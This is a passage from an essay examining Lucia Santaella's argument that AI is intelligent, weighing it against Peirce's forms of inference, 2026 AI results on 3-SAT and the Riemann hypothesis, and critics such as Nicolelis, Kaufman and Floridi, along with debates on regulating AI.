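Santaella writes in the UFMG article that AI works effectively with deductive reasoning. For systems that generalise from data, "deductive" is at best partly accurate, as Peirce's example of a bag of beans shows. If all the beans in a bag are white and a handful comes from that bag, the handful must be white. This is deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Inferring from a white handful that all the beans in the bag are white is induction, and the next handful may prove it wrong. Guessing that some white beans on a table came from a bag known to hold only white beans is abduction, which Peirce first called hypothesis. This guess may also be wrong, because the beans could have come from somewhere else.

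The one-weight program combines deduction with induction. Once its weight has reached 1, an input of 5 must give an output of 5. But 5 may not be the output the trainer wants, because the single example, in which an input of 2 should give 2, also fits the rule "always answer 2".

Santaella gave a better account a year later in *Novos dilemas da IA*, which describes AI as a hybrid of induction and deduction typical of statistics. She identifies the inductive part with Peirce's quantitative induction, which estimates a proportion in a whole class from the proportion in a sample. She adds that AI systems take their data from reality and must answer to it, because reality is the first to say "no" to a mistake.

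### Abduction and a refuted hypothesis

In the same essay, Santaella attributes abduction only to people, calling it a mixture of instinct and reason and "for now a human privilege". Earlier that year, she had told Ormaneze that this human potential lay behind every scientific discovery. Abduction typically starts from a surprise. Someone who finds the kitchen floor wet on a dry morning suspects the dishwasher, because a leak would make the wet floor unsurprising. The suspicion still needs testing. Peirce was struck that people find true explanations after a few guesses, although the possible explanations are endless. He inferred that the human mind has an instinct for guessing suited to the world it evolved in.

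Results from 2026 challenge this privilege and the claim that AI only responds to available data. The clearest result concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values for a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition has up to three parts, such as "Ana comes, or Bruno comes, or Carla stays away". With thirty guests, there are more than a billion combinations. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. If they were right, better methods might shrink the exponent to a small fraction of *n* but could not make it grow more slowly than *n*. Hundreds if not thousands of results about the difficulty of other problems relied on this hypothesis, according to *ETH is Dead,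 Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026).

The hypothesis is false. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n* and which also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October 2026, using 14 million output tokens (fragments of words) and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The proof also exists in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis independently.

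Checking such a proof is deduction in the strictest sense, so "deductive" fits this work better than it fit the predictive systems Santaella was writing about. Finding the proof is less clearly deductive, because the definition of 3-SAT doesn't indicate which method to try. Santaella could reply that Peirce counted all mathematics as deductive, but he also distinguished routine deductions from those that need an inventive step, such as drawing an extra line in a geometrical figure. The model made inventive steps of this kind, which come close to abduction, although explaining a wet floor from facts that may be incomplete or misleading is not quite the same skill.

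An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, shows more of the process. In August 2026, Anthropic described how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which wrote hundreds of short programs and ran thousands of numerical checks. They found a new lower bound, a partial result rather than a proof. Proposing an idea, working out its consequences and testing them is Peirce's sequence of abduction, deduction and induction.

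Something must have guided the model's guesses, despite the 650 failures, because there are far too many possible mathematical arguments for blind trial and error to work. Habits formed in training arguably do for the model what instinct does for Peirce's guesser. If Santaella insisted that only a biological instinct counts, abduction would be human by definition, and she could no longer call it a human privilege "for now".

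The claim about available data is no stronger. In her lecture on art in *Inteligência artificial*, Santaella (2025) warns that image generators depend on the user's command and tend towards the average of the pictures they were trained on. Artists have to work against this, as Giselle Beiguelman did with the software's age bias when creating images of forgotten women. The 3-SAT result went against the average, since Brunner and colleagues report that it shocked researchers. The model did draw on existing mathematics, and the paper's 92 references range from tensor networks to the octonions, a system of eight-dimensional numbers. But mathematicians also draw on earlier work, so if "responding to available data" covers this result, it covers most human discoveries too.

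The discovery has no practical use yet. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives the problem size at which the new method overtakes older ones. For one version of the counting problem, improvements lowered this size from about $2^{33858}$ conditions to about $2^{420}$, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The lack of practical use hardly affects the discovery's value as evidence about hypothesis-making, because the hypothesis was about what is possible in principle.

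### Creation and feeling

Santaella's own view of creativity makes it difficult to dismiss such results as uncreative. She told Ormaneze that she looks less at what happens inside the creator than at whether the works produce effects such as surprise, wonder and admiration. The computer scientist Donald Knuth described such effects in March 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. "Shock! Shock!" he wrote, and praised the advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

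In the lecture on art, Santaella maintains that AI doesn't create alone, and adds that perhaps humans never did either. The model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis didn't create alone in the sense that people built and trained it, and presumably someone gave it the problem. But the artist in her example corrects the software's images one after another, and nobody corrected the model that way while it produced the core of the 3-SAT algorithm.

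Knuth also wrote of his joy at learning that his conjecture had a nice solution. The proof would be equally correct whether or not the model felt anything. The 2026 results also don't affect Santaella's points about the body, since a proof needs no hands or sense of smell. They test her claim about judging changing situations only slightly, because the rules of mathematics stay the same while one works and a computer can confirm a correct answer. A nurse deciding which patient to see first in a crowded ward faces changing conditions and can't have a computer confirm the choice.

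## Where does the book stand in the Portuguese-language debate on AI?

Some of the best-known writers on AI in Brazil answer no to Santaella's question. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis holds that only organisms can be intelligent. Dora Kaufman, who teaches at PUC-SP with Santaella, has called AI pure statistics. The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose interviews appear in Brazilian publications, grants machines agency but not intelligence.

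### Neither intelligent nor artificial

Nicolelis, known for his work connecting brains to machines, argued in a 2020 book that AI is not intelligent. *A inteligência artificial não é inteligente nem artificial* (Silva and Paniago, 2025) quotes and defends his argument. In his view, intelligence comes from billions of neurons interacting in a changing environment, after millions of years of evolution, whereas AI applies statistical methods to large databases. He acknowledges that programs have beaten champions at chess and Go, but doesn't count them as intelligent because they don't create, understand or generalise. A program fed all of Mozart's symphonies, he argues, could produce more music like Mozart's, but nothing like Bach, the Beatles or Elton John.

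A system trained on one composer would probably stay close to that composer, but a person who had heard only Mozart would also be unlikely to write "Yesterday", and developers now train systems on many musicians' work. The claim that AI creates nothing is also hard to defend now that a Claude model has found a 3-SAT algorithm that refuted a widely held hypothesis. Nicolelis qualifies his own verdict, saying that AI isn't intelligent "considering the human context of the definition". Santaella could accept that statement, since she also says that machine intelligence isn't human.

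In a 2023 interview with the journalist Breno Altman, he said he added "nor artificial" because people create and train the algorithms, which carry their makers' values and prejudices. This is an odd use of "artificial", which normally means made by people. His point is that AI depends on humans. Silva and Paniago illustrate this with Google's Gemini, which they asked to correct a sentence containing "professoras e professores" (female and male teachers). Gemini kept only the masculine "professores" and explained that the masculine plural includes both. They see this as an inherited bias. But a human copy-editor who had learned the same rule might make the same change, so the bias doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

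Silva and Paniago contradict Santaella most directly when they write that AI can't learn from its mistakes because it lacks self-criticism. As a general statement this is wrong, since neural networks do adjust their weights in response to errors. The claim is more plausible if it means only that a program adjusting its weights doesn't think about why it went wrong, as a doctor might after a missed diagnosis.

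Kaufman's *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* (2022) has a chapter that calls AI pure statistics. This roughly describes how most current systems work, but it implies that they aren't intelligent only if statistical processes can't produce intelligence. A physiologist could just as truthfully describe a brain as cells exchanging charged particles, and that wouldn't show that the brain lacked intelligence. A critic could fairly reply that people know from their own case that brains produce understanding, but don't know that statistics can. However, Santaella doesn't require understanding for intelligence.

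### Agency without intelligence

Floridi, who directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale, makes the most developed case against the word "intelligence". In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), published in the same month as Santaella's book, he argues that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. He holds that language models process the form of texts, not their meaning. He doesn't dismiss them as parrots, because they synthesise texts in new ways, and he adds that parrots are more intelligent than any AI.

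He explained this kind of agency in an interview with Vilaça, Karasinski and Candiotto (2024), *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence*. An AI system interacts with the world, learns from the results and can change its own rules, whereas a river changes its valley but learns nothing from doing so. He therefore places AI somewhere between the river and a human being, a middle ground he thinks has no precedent in history.

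This is very close to Santaella's reasons for calling algorithms intelligent. She and Floridi both start from what systems do, and they largely agree on what systems do. But Floridi reserves "intelligence" for something that grasps meaning and context, whereas Santaella thinks learning is enough. Striano discusses Floridi's position in *Can artificial agents act?* and suggests that whether solving problems counts as intelligence probably depends on the definition.

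Floridi does offer arguments for his definition. A visitor who finds clean plates on Floridi's table can't tell whether Floridi or the dishwasher washed them, but this doesn't make the two alike. Similarly, a poem that could have come from either a person or ChatGPT doesn't show that the two work in the same way. Santaella agrees that they work differently. The dishwasher is also a poor stand-in for AI by Floridi's own account, because it doesn't learn.

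His jigsaw example is better. A person assembling a 5,000-piece picture of Copacabana looks for sea, sky and faces, while a machine turns the pieces over and fits them together by shape alone. An observer who sees the finished puzzle wrongly assumes that the machine understood the picture. The example shows that one can succeed at a task without grasping what it is about, but not that the machine lacks intelligence, since a person who could finish the puzzle with the pieces face down would seem remarkably clever about shapes.

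Floridi also imagines a chess program in a building where the fire alarm goes off. The human player leaves, but the program keeps playing until the fire destroys it. This is a good argument against calling the program generally intelligent, and Santaella makes a similar point about human common sense. But the example can't show that the program lacks intelligence at chess.

Vilaça and colleagues record him calling "artificial intelligence" a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor. If the term were contradictory, he wouldn't need the jigsaw or the fire alarm to make his case, and no future machine could prove him wrong. Yet in the same answer he imagines someone looking back in ten years and finding him silly, which could happen only if his claim depended on facts about machines.

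He argues that machines without intelligence succeed so often because people have organised the world around them. A driverless car relies on satellites and painted lines, and would be lost on an open track in the Brazilian countryside. He worries that rebuilding a city for such cars would push aside the people who live there. His argument explains the car better than the 3-SAT result, because the model drew mostly on literature that mathematicians had written for one another, not for machines. People also do better with roads, alphabets and schools, and Santaella treats such supports as part of how human intelligence grew.

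Floridi told his Brazilian interviewers that the name "artificial intelligence" would survive. People speak of horsepower without looking for horses in the engine, and he hoped they would come to hear "artificial intelligence" the same way. He still objects to the name, though. Instituto Humanitas Unisinos' *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* (2026), an interview published in Portuguese on 3 December, introduces him as someone who finds the change AI represents "surprising" but insists that people not call AI intelligence.

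In Portugal, the computer scientist Arlindo Oliveira is closer to Santaella on this question. In *The Digital Mind* (2017), he takes seriously the possibility that computers could support minds as brains do. He argues from computing and biology rather than from Peirce's theory of signs, and he writes more about future minds than about whether present systems should be called intelligent.

### Santaella's charge of denial

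In the UFMG article, Santaella calls people who deny that AI has any intelligence "negacionistas", a word Brazilians commonly use for those who deny climate change or the value of vaccines. She describes their statements as a litany and thinks most of them rest on the assumption that intelligence is exclusively human, so any other kind must be a corruption of it or no intelligence at all. She cites Daniela Rus, a roboticist at MIT, who says that non-specialists hear "intelligence" and think of the human kind.

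Santaella finds it curious that people readily accept intelligence in animals and even plants but raise all kinds of objections to it in machines. She traces this to an old wish to separate organisms from machines, which she finds in Descartes and later in Heidegger. People also still picture a machine as a set of parts to take apart and rebuild, and they dislike imagining their own bodies that way. Speech and gesture feel natural because they stay in the body, while writing, cameras and computers feel alien because they put human abilities outside it.

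She also blames a revival of the Enlightenment ideas of the sovereign subject, individualism, intention and free will. In her account, twentieth-century philosophers including Foucault, Deleuze, Derrida and Lyotard demolished these ideas, and people now invoke them to protect the human monopoly on intelligence.

Descartes's influence does not explain why people accept intelligence in animals but not in machines, because he regarded animals as machines, and someone who followed him would deny intelligence to both. People have a simpler reason to accept it in dogs, which share ancestors with humans, have similar brains and visibly want things. Plant intelligence is also more controversial than Santaella suggests. Thirty-six plant scientists signed a 2007 article objecting to the idea of "plant neurobiology", partly because plants have no neurons.

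### Actants and the nonhuman turn

This reply is based on ideas from a broad movement against treating humans as the centre of everything. Santaella begins with speculative realism, a philosophical movement that she dates to a workshop at Goldsmiths in London on 27 April 2007. Its members wanted philosophy to turn towards objects after a century of concentrating on language and the human subject. She connects this with debates about the posthuman, which concern how technology changes human beings. Donna Haraway's 1985 *Cyborg Manifesto* helped to shape those debates.

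The French sociologist Bruno Latour is the most useful of her sources here. He used the word "actant" for anything that affects what others do, including people, animals, instruments and institutions. One of his examples is a speed bump, which makes drivers slow down as a police officer would. In actor-network theory, the approach associated with him, researchers trace all these influences without assuming that people act and things merely serve them.

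By the 2010s, scholars were grouping such approaches under the name "nonhuman turn", which covers work on animals, bodies, climate and artificial life, among other subjects. Santaella links it with the Anthropocene, the proposed name for a geological period marked by human damage to the planet. She argues that if humans have done so much harm while thinking themselves the only intelligent species, they have reason to reconsider that claim. She also says the internet of things is turning inert objects into "sentient" beings that communicate. She presumably means that the objects have sensors, since she says in the same article that machines feel nothing.

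These sources give Santaella grounds for not presuming that humans are unique, but they don't establish that machines are intelligent. In Latour's sense, a speed bump is an actant, though nobody considers it intelligent. His idea therefore supports agency without intelligence, which is nearly Floridi's position. Santaella still needs her argument from learning to get from agency to intelligence.

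### Motives and mechanisms

Santaella's diagnosis fits some critics better than others. It fits Nicolelis, who, as Silva and Paniago present him, explicitly takes human intelligence as the standard. She can fairly ask him why that standard should apply to a machine when it doesn't apply to an octopus.

Floridi is harder to place. Vilaça and colleagues quote him as saying of the many forms of intelligence that "it means being human", which sounds like the assumption Santaella attacks. But he also says that a cat needs some intelligence to catch a mouse, so he doesn't restrict intelligence to people. He draws the line at understanding, and his jigsaw example is meant to show that machines lack it. Accusing him of protecting human privilege doesn't answer that argument, which could be good even if he were prejudiced.

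Floridi attributes motives to the other side, saying that people who promote superintelligence have money, power and fame to gain from it. He may be right, but that wouldn't show that their predictions are false, just as a wish to protect human pride wouldn't show that Nicolelis is wrong.

Santaella argues more directly in the same article that algorithms learn and that a different kind of intelligence is still intelligence. This answers Nicolelis's claim that only organisms have intelligence, since he would have to say what learning in an organism achieves that learning in a machine can't. It only partly answers Floridi, who already accepts that machines learn. She still needs to show him that understanding isn't necessary for intelligence, or that sign action is already a modest kind of understanding, as some followers of Peirce maintain.

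### A fourth wound

Santaella and Kaufman extended the diagnosis in 2024, after ChatGPT had made the dispute much more public. They start from a 1917 essay in which Sigmund Freud described three blows to human self-love. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and psychoanalysis showed that people aren't masters even of their own minds. In 1993 the historian Bruce Mazlish argued that people would also have to give up a fourth belief, that humans are separate from machines. Santaella and Kaufman propose that generative AI is now dealing this fourth blow.

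Injured pride is a plausible explanation of why ChatGPT caused more alarm than the image generators released earlier in 2022. Image generators threatened artists and designers, whereas ChatGPT encroached on conversation, an ability nearly everyone has and had thought exclusively human. But injured pride is difficult to test as an explanation of why people deny that AI is intelligent, because both calm and angry denials could count as signs of it.

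In *No debemos intentar frenar la IA*, Fontevecchia (2026) introduces Floridi as holding that the digital revolution is the fourth to displace humans from the centre, after those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. Santaella and Kaufman tell almost the same story. Floridi accepts the displacement but still refuses to call AI intelligent, so wounded pride can't be the whole explanation for that refusal.

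Kaufman's part in the paper is surprising, because it criticises people who say that the name is a mistake, and her own 2022 book had called AI pure statistics. The paper cites that book on machine learning but doesn't discuss whether her view changed. She could hold both views, because "statistics" can describe the mechanism while "intelligent" describes what the mechanism achieves. The paper itself has passages that favour each view. Santaella and Kaufman write that ChatGPT "regurgitates" combinations of human texts, and object when the historian Yuval Harari and his co-authors credit AI with an autonomy it doesn't have. A few pages later they criticise the "peremptory certainty" with which people proclaim that AI isn't intelligent.

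Their remark that a chatbot doesn't work alone, because a user has to activate it, was also more accurate in 2023 than it is in 2026. A person still starts most systems, but the model that found the 3-SAT algorithm worked without further human input once it was started.

### Regulation without a pause

Santaella calls AI intelligent, but she is not complacent about it. The title of her 2023 book on ChatGPT, *Há como deter a invasão do ChatGPT?*, means "Is there a way to stop the ChatGPT invasion?" In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. In 2024, Santaella thought governments should regulate research rather than pause it.

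Her reasons come from her general view that every technology brings both benefits and harms, and that people should face the resulting dilemmas directly. Santaella and Kaufman call regulation "necessary and urgent", citing deepfakes and misinformation among the dangers, but say these concerns shouldn't hide the new paths AI may open for human knowledge. Floridi agrees with her at least on not trying to stop AI, as the title of his interview with Fontevecchia makes clear.

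Santaella (2025), in *A inteligência artificial sob a égide da ética*, returns to the example of writing. Plato's dialogues include the complaint that writing would weaken memory. Individual memories probably did suffer, but writing is also why people can still read Plato. She says the benefits of AI are self-evident, while its harms must be fought. She defends regulation "vehemently" but says she isn't a specialist in it, and she concentrates on ethics.

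The paper's main argument is that predictive and generative AI need different ethical treatment. Companies commission predictive systems from developers, and a fault can enter at any stage, from the choice of data to the way a business uses the forecast. If a bank's system unfairly rejects a loan (not Santaella's example), someone can in principle trace the problem through those stages. Generative AI went straight to the public, so the choices of millions of users matter too. Santaella doubts that the usual principles, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, are enough in either case, because these terms, though valuable, are ambiguous in practice.

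Ambivalence alone isn't enough to choose between regulation and a pause, since a pause is one way of regulating. In the same paper, Santaella says that AI has outgrown the understanding of even the most capable professionals. That claim could support a pause, because it is hard to write good rules for a system that its makers don't understand. She also warns about biases that violate fundamental rights. Those rights owe a good deal to the Enlightenment, so she can't want to discard its whole legacy.

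### Readers of the book

The book itself seems to have received little public discussion. Ferraro and Coelho's review in the journal *Galáxia* covers her book on ChatGPT instead. Nöth, Lima and Ferreira Junior do cite *A inteligência artificial é inteligente?*, and Nöth draws on it more substantially than the other two. They are sympathetic readers who share Santaella's interest in semiotics. Barbosa, who rejects the idea of machine interpretation, cites only her older work. None of this shows that the book has changed the wider Brazilian debate.

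Santaella probably uses the book herself against Floridi. In the 2025 paper, she calls his distinction between agency and intelligence "mistaken" and cites pages 100 to 105 of a work she published in 2023. Those pages fall within the range Nöth cites from the book, in the part on why the action of signs is intelligent action. If she means that passage, her objection is that anything able to pursue an end through signs already has some intelligence, so Floridi's agents must have some too. Floridi could ask why this doesn't make a river intelligent, since it reaches the sea by whatever route the land allows. Santaella could answer that a river doesn't learn, which is also how Floridi distinguishes it from AI.
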